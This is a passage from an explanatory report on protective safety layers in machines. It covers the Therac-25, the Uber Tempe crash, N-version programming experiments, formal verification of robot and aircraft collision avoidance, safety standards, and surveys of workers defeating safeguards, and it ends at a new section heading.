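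Another automatic protection cut off customers to balance the lost generation. This is the standard response to a shortage, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage and may have made the collapse worse, since reducing the load on power lines tends to raise their voltage.

In its final report, summarized by ENTSO-E (2026), the European grid operators' expert panel attributes the blackout to the disconnections combined with other causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid reductions in output. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel singled out the system's inability to control overvoltage as a factor. The blackout had raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy, but in Digital Substation's interpretation, the report describes a failure of voltage management, not of a particular technology.

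Small solar installations can protect themselves without responding to the state of the wider grid. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, many of the installations' inverters, which connect the panels to the grid, disconnected because of high local voltage. This can happen even when voltage on the main transmission lines is within limits.

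The panel recommended changes to make the grid more resilient. Spain had already approved rules in June 2025 that let wind and solar plants actively control voltage. Plants could also tolerate high voltage for longer before disconnecting, but this would put their equipment at greater risk of damage. An owner who sets a cautious limit gains some protection but shifts some of the risk to everyone else, so someone has to coordinate the settings.

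### What the design answers give up

A disagreement check makes false activations rarer but leaves the machine unprotected more often. Suppose each of two independent sensors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a false high reading during a flight. A system that uses one sensor will act wrongly on 1 flight in 100,000. If both sensors must read high, this falls to 1 in 10 billion, but on about 1 flight in 50,000 the sensors disagree and the protection is unavailable. This trade-off is easy to accept for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly without it. An aircraft that depends on the protection needs a third sensor to settle the disagreement, and the software that compares the sensors may have flaws of its own, as it did on the A330.

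Limiting a layer's authority reduces the damage a false activation can do, but it also reduces the danger the layer can handle. If Auto GCAS had only been able to nudge the controls, it could not have saved the unconscious pilot over Arizona. The limit also has to cover the total effect of repeated activations. A robot whose safety layer may back it up at most 10 cm at a time can still fall down the stairs if the layer triggers repeatedly.

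Allowing the layer to activate only once solves this problem, but then it cannot help again if its first attempt was too weak or something undid it. A single activation suits a handling aid better than a collision-avoidance system, which may need to act several times in a row.

An operator override works only if the operator understands the problem and has time to act. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before its crash, and that crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but the next crew did not switch it off. On Qantas flight 72, the pitch-down was over before the captain's stick input took effect, and the Cruise car had nobody in the driver's seat. An override also lets an operator cancel a correct action, so it weakens the safety layer in emergencies where the operator is wrong.

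None of these measures would have fixed the problem with Chernobyl's control rods. A person pressed the shutdown button, so requiring sensors to agree would not have helped, and there was no time to reverse the rods' movement. The remedy was to make the shutdown work from every state in which someone might need it. Dyatlov quotes an official of the design institute who wrote that moving a control rod in one direction should never switch between slowing the reaction and speeding it up. Engineers can check a rule like this for each position of the rod and each state of the core. Designers of other protective systems should likewise test the protective action from unusual states as well as expected ones.

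### Harm caused and harm prevented

These failures do not show that protective systems do more harm than good overall, because the accidents they cause are investigated but those they prevent may go unrecorded. A layer is worth having if it prevents more harm in real emergencies than it causes by acting wrongly, and whether it does varies from system to system.

The best counts come from cars. In the PARTS data, cars with automatic emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 115,248 times. The figures imply that they would have done so about 226,000 times without the system, so the braking and its warnings prevented roughly 111,000 crashes. False braking would have to cause a very large number of crashes to cancel this benefit.

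NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States up to 2017. It also attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Many of those killed were children or people sitting too close to the airbag. Although airbags saved far more people than they killed, the deaths justified a redesign, and later airbags inflate with less force or switch off when a child is in the seat.

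No count exists of the crashes that the A330's protection has prevented, but if it prevented even one fatal crash in the 28 million flight hours before the Qantas accident, it did far more good than harm. MCAS looks much worse because its false activations led to two crashes that killed 346 people, and it is not known to have prevented any. If the MAX is stable without MCAS, the original version of the system probably had almost no safety benefit.

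A nuclear reactor must have emergency shutdown, so the remedy after Chernobyl was to repair the rods. The grid devices also protect generators and large transformers, which can take months to replace. Digital Substation reports that Portugal had its power back in 12 hours and Spain in 16. If the high voltage had destroyed that equipment, parts of both countries might have waited much longer.

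## Whether the layer can be checked and fails independently

Premise 4 of the six-premise argument is that the layer is simple enough to check and does not fail together with the controller it guards. These two claims need separate evidence. A complete check would rule out any mistakes the layer shares with the controller, but in practice some may remain, and the two may also depend on the same sensors or power supply.

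### Sha's reliability model

Sha's case for a simple core starts from three assumptions: complex programs have more bugs, the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and every project has a limited budget. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides adapted from Sha's own, combines them in a formula for the probability *R* that a program runs for a time *t* without failing:

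*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*).

Here *C* is the program's complexity, *E* is its developers' effort, and *k* is a constant. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo defines complexity as the number of steps needed to verify the program rather than to run it.

Suppose a program with a complexity of 1 and an effort of 1 fails once in ten years on average. With the same total budget, the team could instead write three versions and let them vote, so that the system works as long as two are right. Each version then gets a third of the effort and fails three times as often. Or the team could divide the budget equally between the full program and a backup that handles only the critical functions and has a tenth of the complexity. If all failures are independent, and the system always switches to the backup when it should, the formula gives these chances of failure:

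| How the team uses its budget | Within five weeks | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One full program | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Three full programs that vote | 0.24% | 16.7% |
| One full program and a simple backup | 0.004% | 0.4% |

The simple backup is by far the best choice over both periods, which is why Sha favors it. Foo concludes that a single program nearly always does better than three that vote, but over five weeks the three fail less often. By this formula, voting is more reliable whenever a single program would have less than about a 4 percent chance of failing, and safety engineers usually want a much lower chance. The case against voting therefore depends mostly on whether the programs fail independently.

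### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran them all on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

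Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were geometric. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input where the second did. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. People working separately seem to make mistakes at the same difficult points.

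The experiment refuted the assumption of independence for this problem, but it did not show that voting is useless. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that the programs had been developed casually and tested too little, and that UCLA's own experiments had turned out differently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than UCLA's in the cases where UCLA had published failure rates. They also pointed out that UCLA had counted only identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, which is what matters.

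A group led by NASA then ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently, although one of the critics took part. According to the abstract of *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, spare hardware works because parts can wear out independently, but this success does not carry over to software, where design faults need not show up independently. A stricter development process might still reduce shared mistakes, but the critics had no data showing that it does.

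In Knight and Leveson's data, an average program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, and a vote among three programs failed on 0.004 percent, an improvement of about 18 times. Anyone who assumed that the programs failed independently would have predicted an improvement of more than 600 times.

More testing cannot show that the layer and the controller fail independently in the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need. At the rate commercial aviation requires, one failure per billion hours, a single computer would run for 114,000 years on average before failing.

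Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the method because language models can now write many versions cheaply. The lower cost weakens Sha's objection about the budget but not the one about shared mistakes, which may be more common if one model writes all the versions.

Two versions of a program are more useful when a disagreement between them leads to a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg in which two programs controlled the signals, and the signals turned red if the results differed. Such a system causes harm only if both programs make the same mistake. A fallback controller reduces this risk further because its task is simpler than the main controller's, so it avoids many of the difficult points where both might go wrong.

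### How a shared cause changes the accident rate

Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, and the layer fails one in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, an accident happens once every 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million hours.

Now suppose that 1 percent of the controller's errors have a cause that also disables the layer. Those errors alone produce an accident every 100,000 hours, so the machine is about 100 times more dangerous than the first calculation suggested. In general, if the controller errs at a rate *r*, a share *s* of its errors also disables the layer, and the layer fails on a fraction *q* of the rest, the accident rate is

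*r*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*].

| Errors that also disable the layer | Layer's other failures | Hours per accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 99,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 99,900 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 909,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000,000 |

Once 1 percent of the errors have a shared cause, making the layer ten times more reliable hardly helps, while removing nine-tenths of the shared causes makes accidents about nine times rarer. Engineers who already have a good layer should therefore usually work next on separating it from the controller.

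Several kinds of shared cause are realistic:

- **Sensors.** If the planner and the layer use the same camera, glare can hide an obstacle from both. A layer with its own sensor still has a problem if nothing checks that sensor, as with MCAS.
- **Power.** A drop in battery voltage can shut down both computers.
- **Processor.** Nav2's Collision Monitor runs on the robot's ordinary processor, so one crash can stop both the planner and the monitor.
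- **Map.** Auto GCAS relies on a stored terrain map. If a pilot navigates by a display that uses the same data, an error in it can mislead them both.
- **Requirements.** If the specification gives the braking distance for a dry floor, the planner and the layer will both brake too late on a wet one, even if different teams wrote them.

Separate pieces of hardware can still fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The Boeing 777 protects against flaws in a particular chip by using processors from three manufacturers in each control channel, according to Foo.

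If a safety layer fails because it loses power or its processor, the failure is easier to make harmless than failures with other causes. The motors can be built to run only while they receive a continuous signal from the layer, as in an emergency-stop circuit. The machine then stops if the layer loses either one, which is harmless where stopping is safe. A layer with a wrong map or a blinded sensor keeps sending the signal, so this design doesn't protect against those failures.

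The share of failures that have a common cause is also hard to measure. In this example, one machine running day and night would have a shared failure about every 11 years, so a manufacturer with a few prototypes could easily see none and conclude that the layer was independent.

### Proofs for ground robots

A proof can cover every situation within a mathematical model, including those that no test has reached. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to establish when a robot may accelerate or choose a new curve. With stationary obstacles, its distance from the nearest one must exceed

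*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*),

where *v* is the robot's speed, *b* its braking rate, *A* its greatest acceleration and *ε* the longest time between two decisions. For the robot that approached a staircase at 0.3 m/s, this gives 8.2 cm, the same as the earlier step-by-step calculation. If the condition does not hold, the robot must brake. The proof applies to any planner that obeys the condition.

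Moving obstacles make safety harder to define, because no robot can avoid every collision that a careless driver might cause. Mitsch and colleagues prove several versions of safety. One is passive safety, which means that the robot never collides while it is moving, provided that obstacles stay below a known speed. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s that makes a decision every 0.05 seconds and can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s² needs 0.60 m of clearance from a stationary obstacle. The robot takes up to 1.1 seconds to stop, during which a person walking toward it at 1 m/s covers 1.1 m, so passive safety requires 1.70 m.

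A passively safe robot may still stop directly in front of a forklift that has no room to brake. Under passive safety, the crash is not the robot's fault, because the robot was standing still. Passive friendly safety rules this out by also leaving the obstacle enough room to stop. If the person needs half a second to react and then slows down at 2 m/s², that adds 0.75 m, for a total of 2.45 m. The proof must then also assume a longest reaction time and a weakest braking rate for everyone the robot might meet. Passive friendly safety seems the better goal around people and vehicles, because a crash can injure someone even when the robot is not at fault.

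For robots that cannot see in every direction, the researchers prove a weaker property. The robot must be able to stop within the area it can see, and anything that approaches from outside that area is responsible for avoiding it. This property suits a road with lanes better than a crowded room.

### Billions of counterexamples in ACAS X

An aircraft safety system that is too large to prove correct directly has to be checked another way. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent midair collisions, advises pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either, but a pilot has to act on the advice. Its core is a table of scores that its designers computed by weighing the risk of a collision against the disruption of interrupting pilots.

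In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) first worked out, without using the table, the situations in which each piece of advice is safe. They proved that a pilot who follows the advice from such a situation will never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. The proof assumes that the other aircraft keeps a straight course and a constant vertical speed, and that the pilot responds within a set time and with at least a set acceleration.

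The researchers then compared these results with a development version of the table. They checked all 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice, which took a cluster of 480 processor cores about eight days. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition and some other advice would have met it.

| Condition on the advice | Counterexamples | Share of combinations |
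|---|---|---|
| Safe even if the pilot follows it forever | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 2.3 to 2.4% |
| Safe if later advice can correct it | 32 to 899 million | 0.005 to 0.14% |

The ranges come from different assumptions about how quickly and strongly pilots respond. Many of the counterexamples may be harmless, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. Some combinations are more common than others in real flights, so these shares are not accident rates. The check assumed perfect sensors and covered only the points stored in the table, whereas ACAS X interpolates between them. Even so, it gave the developers specific cases to examine that ordinary flight tests would have been unlikely to reach.

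The assumption that pilots comply also matters. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after an air traffic controller's instructions conflicted with those of the older system, TCAS. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops a different assumption by letting the other aircraft make its own decisions, including unhelpful ones.

Such proofs are laborious. The original one took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to automate part of that work. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the proof over when engineers rewrite the safety condition in another form. So a layer may be simple enough to check only for a team with the right specialists, although better tools are reducing the work required.

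### When the machine no longer matches the model

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that a safety proof applies to a real machine only as far as the model describes that machine. The delivery robot whose proof left out wheel slip was supposed to stay within 1 m of its path but strayed more than 11 m from it. The robot in the earlier example needs 3.9 m to be passively safe when someone runs toward it at 3 m/s, and a proof that assumes walking speed does not cover this case.

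One remedy is to check the model's assumptions while the machine runs. A method called ModelPlex generates a monitor from the verified model and a proof that the monitor is correct. Like the decision logic in Simplex, the monitor can reject a command and switch to a fallback. It also checks whether the machine and its surroundings behave as the model predicts. For example, a robot that brakes at 0.9 m/s² should lose 0.045 m/s in 0.05 seconds. If it loses only 0.02 m/s, its wheels are probably slipping. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors measure their state imprecisely or incompletely.

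A monitor of this kind may detect too late that an assumption has failed. In the case of the slipping robot, it detects the slip only when the robot brakes, and by then the robot may already be too close to the edge. The proof for the fallback also relies on the failed assumption.

Physical damage can make both layers fail together, because it may disrupt the complex controller and also make the fallback's recoverable set wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's behavior has departed from the model. The fallback takes over if this estimate exceeds a threshold or if the machine is about to leave the recoverable set. The fallback is designed to tolerate the change, so its set remains valid after damage such as extra friction in a wheel. This works only if the damage stays within known limits and the sensors and actuators still function,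 so the guarantee doesn't cover a broken brake.

### How standards express confidence

Buyers and regulators rarely read proofs, so they rely on standards. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously:

| Performance level | Average hours between dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 100,000 to 333,000 |
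| c | 333,000 to 1 million |
| d | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10 million to 100 million |

These figures describe random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes how to develop and test it, because nobody can calculate a failure rate for an undiscovered mistake. The standard also has a checklist for common-cause failures, which awards points for measures such as separating cables, using different technologies and protecting against voltage surges. A design with two channels needs at least 65 points out of 100. The checklist concerns the channels of the safety function, so a high score does not indicate how often the layer and a learned planner above it will fail for the same reason.

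ASTM F3269, an aircraft standard for runtime assurance, requires developers to establish confidence in the monitor, the switch and the fallback in proportion to the hazard, but allows weaker evidence for the complex function. This closely follows Sha's reasoning and makes it essential to separate the complex function from the other three components.

Both approaches become difficult when the safety function learns. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body, rather than the manufacturer alone, to assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning. The regulation applies from January 20, 2027, though some older documents give January 14, the date before a correction listed by IBF Solutions. In a *Joint industry position*, manufacturers asked for at least 24 more months before the assessment rules for AI take effect, but an amendment adopted by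 the European Union in July 2026 does not include this delay.

The amendment instead changes which law contains the detailed requirements for AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, for example, a vision system that detects people could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must now add the AI Act's relevant requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. For about a year and a half, manufacturers will therefore have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements, possibly without its detailed rules for AI.

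The amended AI Act also counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if the system is meant only for convenience or efficiency. A manufacturer could argue that a learned planner is not a safety component if the layer beneath it reliably makes the planner's errors harmless. That argument would fail if one fault could disable both the planner and the layer.

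## Safety interlocks removed or switched off

Premise 5 of the six-premise argument is that the layer stays switched on. This can be false even if the layer works perfectly, because a designer may leave a protective device out of the next model, or a worker may tape down a switch that gets in the way. Many of these devices are interlocks, which block a dangerous action unless a stated condition holds. For example, an interlock on a saw may keep the blade from turning while the guard door is open.

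### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets swept a weak electron beam across the treatment area. For X-ray treatment, a far stronger beam produced X-rays by striking a metal target. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path, and a third position held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient. The strong beam could kill a patient if it came on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

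The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. Its successor, the Therac-25, relied largely on software instead, some of it taken from the Therac-20 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The rest of the prescription was right, so the operator pressed the return key several times and started the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. Such stops were common and had always been harmless, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. Later simulations put the actual dose, delivered in less than a second, at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180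 rads. The patient died five months later. In April the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake while treating another patient, who died within three weeks.

The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when programs running at the same time happen to act in a particular order:

1. The operator typed "x" and moved to the bottom of the screen, and the software recorded that data entry was complete.
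2. One program set the beam's strength for X-rays and began adjusting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about 8 seconds.
3. During those seconds the operator changed the mode to electrons. The program looked for changes only while it adjusted the first magnet, so it missed this one.
4. Another program read the new mode and turned the turntable to the electron position.

The strong beam then reached the patient with no target in the way. The software apparently never checked whether the two settings matched. The radiation saturated the dose monitors, so they gave a low reading. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, explained that they had to type fast. Experienced operators were therefore the most likely to trigger it.

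At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 had been blowing fuses and tripping breakers whenever a new class of students used it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing were triggering the same bug. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance. A good safety record for the Therac-20 was therefore poor evidence that its software would be safe without the protective hardware, because that hardware had masked the software's errors.

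The accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. According to Leveson and Turner, the software checked the turntable's position only if a counter was not zero. A setup routine ran several hundred times before each treatment and added one to the counter on every pass. The counter was a single byte with a maximum value of 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. An operator pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the software skipped the check and turned on the full beam while the turntable was still in the position for the light. Even if every press had a 1 in 256 chance of hitting that moment, a tester who pressed the button 100 times would miss the fault about two-thirds of the time.

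AECL had been very confident in the machine. Its first safety analysis left out the software. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, it blamed a faulty switch, modified the machine and told customers that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a Yakima patient developed a striped burn that December, the hospital's staff did not suspect the machine, partly because of that claim.

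AECL proposed a simple correction, setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value on each pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought this was not enough, since there might be other bugs. Leveson and Turner report that it demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too high, whatever the software commands. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, inspectors later found no errors in the code for scanning the beam and selecting its energy, but the code was too complex for them to have much confidence in it. AECL therefore fitted independent interlocks for those functions too.

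### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, a 2017 Volvo XC90, still had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set it to turn off whenever Uber's own software was driving. On the night of March 18, 2018, the car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

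| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, whom the software classifies as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
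| 0.2 | 40 mph | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it never detected that the pedestrian was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within those limits, and not just to reduce the impact.

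The timeline implies that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. To stop in that distance, it had to brake at about 8.4 m/s². The police calculated that it could brake at 9 m/s² on that road, so it could just have stopped if the brakes had taken full effect instantly. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But removing the delay alone would have helped little, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, and with both limits the car would still have been going about 35 mph at impact.

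Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided a collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, slowing down gave the pedestrian time to get out of the way. Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software predicted a collision. Most of the difference in outcome therefore came from braking promptly and hard.

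These results may be too favorable, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors. The system was also designed to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

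According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while streaming a television show on a phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. But Uber relied on the operator as its main safeguard in emergencies, and a few months earlier it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. People are known to be bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, so an inattentive operator was a foreseeable risk. A second automatic layer is most useful when the operator is inattentive.

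### How often people defeat protective devices

Accident reports do not show how common it is to disable protective devices, so German accident insurers asked people who inspect or work in factories. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) combined a general survey, based on 940 questionnaires, with a closer study of particular machines in the metalworking industry. On average, survey respondents estimated that almost 37 percent of protective devices on machines were permanently or temporarily bypassed. Safety specialists employed by the companies estimated just under a third.

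The researchers also examined 202 machines on which someone had defeated a safety device. More than half dated from 1995 or later, so this was not mainly a problem of old equipment. Defeating a device took 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of the cases needed no special tool or key. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown how to do it.

The benefit operators named most often was faster work, at 23 percent. Others wanted a better view of the process or an easier way to clear faults. In over 9 percent of cases, the work couldn't be done without defeating the device. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. The researchers attribute the operators' lower rating to experience, since someone who has often bypassed a guard without injury comes to believe it is safe. The 202 machines had been involved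 in 27 accidents and 13 near accidents, though not all of these were due to the defeated device.

A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022 from more industries. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2 percent of machines, permanently on 10 percent and temporarily on the rest. Most thought the problem had become less common over the previous decade, but the estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6 percent. This suggests little progress there, although the first survey counted devices rather than machines.

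Both surveys measure opinions, and the second recruited people through trade fairs, magazines and social media, so people most concerned about the issue may have been more likely to answer. Even if the true figures were half as high, they would matter more than the usual measures of reliability. Suppose a type of guard fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, but workers have permanently defeated it on 5 percent of machines. If all the machines are equally dangerous, people will be unprotected about 500 times as often as they would be from guard failures alone.

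EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated safety devices, some of them fatal. Management seems to have a large influence. In DGUV's survey, 36.8 percent of respondents from companies that tolerated the practice said it had caused an accident, compared with 17.9 percent from companies that did not. Small companies are more likely to tolerate it and may differ in other ways, so tolerance may not explain the whole gap.

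### Why people do it

People remove protective devices for several reasons, which call for different remedies:

| Motive | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activations | Uber's one-second delay | Better detection, or a gentler response |
| Two controllers commanding one actuator | Uber's software and Volvo's emergency braking | A rule for which command prevails |
| Faster or easier work | Guards bypassed to find a fault | A safe way to do the same task |
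| Cost | Leaving duplicate hardware out of a new model | Rules that require the hardware |
| Belief that the device is redundant | The Therac-25 | Testing the replacement without the device |

The motives often overlap. Leaving hardware out of the Therac-25 presumably saved money, but AECL could justify it only by trusting the software.

Switching a layer off can also be sensible. Botball is an educational robotics contest run by the KISS Institute for Practical Robotics (KIPR). KIPR's *Professional Development Workshop* (2024) includes instructions to change the Create 3 robot's safety override from "none" to "full" and disable its reflexes. KIPR gives no reason there, but two are plausible. Teams can use the cliff sensors to tell black surfaces from white, and the cliff reflex might treat a black line as a drop. A robot that backs away from everything it touches would also have trouble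 pushing objects. The risk during a contest is low because the robot is small and someone is usually watching it. The risk is higher if a school later uses the same robot near a staircase, because it can now drive faster and no longer backs away from the edge.

Uber had better reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic braking than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies, so signals from one system might have caused false readings in the other. Volvo's brake unit also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake. Two systems that override each other unpredictably may be more dangerous than either one alone, and a false reading could have stopped the car suddenly in traffic. In the 18 months before the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while the software was driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle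 hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these rear-end crashes to needless braking, but they make Uber's concern about sudden stops easier to understand.

The stronger criticism is that Uber switched off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. Uber's software braked less hard than Volvo's, and it did not brake hard at all when a collision was unavoidable. The conflict between the two systems was also solvable. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority when. After that, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software drove.

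Uber also removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. In the Tempe crash, these two changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, even with the same 7 m/s² limit. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about higher speeds. It would have been a reasonable precaution to test at low speed from the start, until the two systems could work together.

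### Making a layer harder to remove

An override that ends automatically can stop a brief exception from becoming permanent. In the 2006 German study, workers who defeated a device for a particular task left it defeated 69 percent of the time when the machine returned to automatic operation. A switch that restored the protection whenever someone selected automatic mode would prevent this. The Create 3 has a limited version which, according to iRobot, temporarily turns all the robot's safety features back on whenever it carries out a built-in autonomous behavior. The robot also has a narrower override that lifts only the limit on reversing. However, KIPR's instructions have users save the full override in the robot's configuration, so restarting the robot does not restore the protection. The timing of an automatic reset also matters, because a layer that came back on mid-maneuver could surprise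 the operator.

A record of each bypass can help investigators and may discourage people from leaving a device off. Hospitals asked AECL for a printed record of what the Therac-25 had done, but AECL said the computer did not have enough memory. Software can also look for signs that someone has defeated a device. If a machine has produced hundreds of parts and its control system has not once registered the loading door being opened, someone has probably bypassed the door switch.

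A record helps only if somebody acts on it. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked those of the operator in the Tempe crash. In DGUV's later survey, about half the respondents said a supervisor had known about a defeated device. Sending such a supervisor another alert would probably change little, so an outside inspector may also need access to the record.

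Removing the incentive seems more promising, because it does not depend on catching anyone. In the later survey, respondents most often associated defeating interlocks with troubleshooting (63 percent), setup (52 percent) and repair (51 percent). Workers often need to watch the machine move during these tasks, and a setup mode can let them do so with the guard open, while the machine moves slowly and only as long as they hold down a button. In the 2006 study, roughly 30 to 40 percent of the machines that workers had altered for setup or automatic operation offered no safe way to do the job without defeating the device.

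How often people defeat a safety device also depends on its type. In the later survey, 45 percent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15 percent said the same of devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. According to DGUV, this is because workers find these less of a hindrance. Before building a machine, designers can use DGUV's matrix to assess the incentive to bypass a device.

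The Create 3's override is an ordinary software setting, so a program that can send the robot driving commands can probably change it too. A badly written planner could then switch off the layer meant to guard against its mistakes. Software cannot switch off the Therac-25's single-pulse circuit in this way. Such circuits may be getting rarer, since Leveson observes in her 2017 retrospective, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

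People can still defeat a hardware interlock with simple tools. Many of the devices in the 2006 study were mechanical switches, and a common way to defeat one was to remove the metal key from the guard door and leave it in the switch, so that the switch registered the door as closed. A switch that accepts only one individually coded key prevents the use of a spare, but a worker may still be able to unscrew the original from the door. Permanently fastening the key makes this harder, but workers may remove the guard itself if it still prevents them from doing the job.

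## Limiting force and energy instead of relying on a protective system

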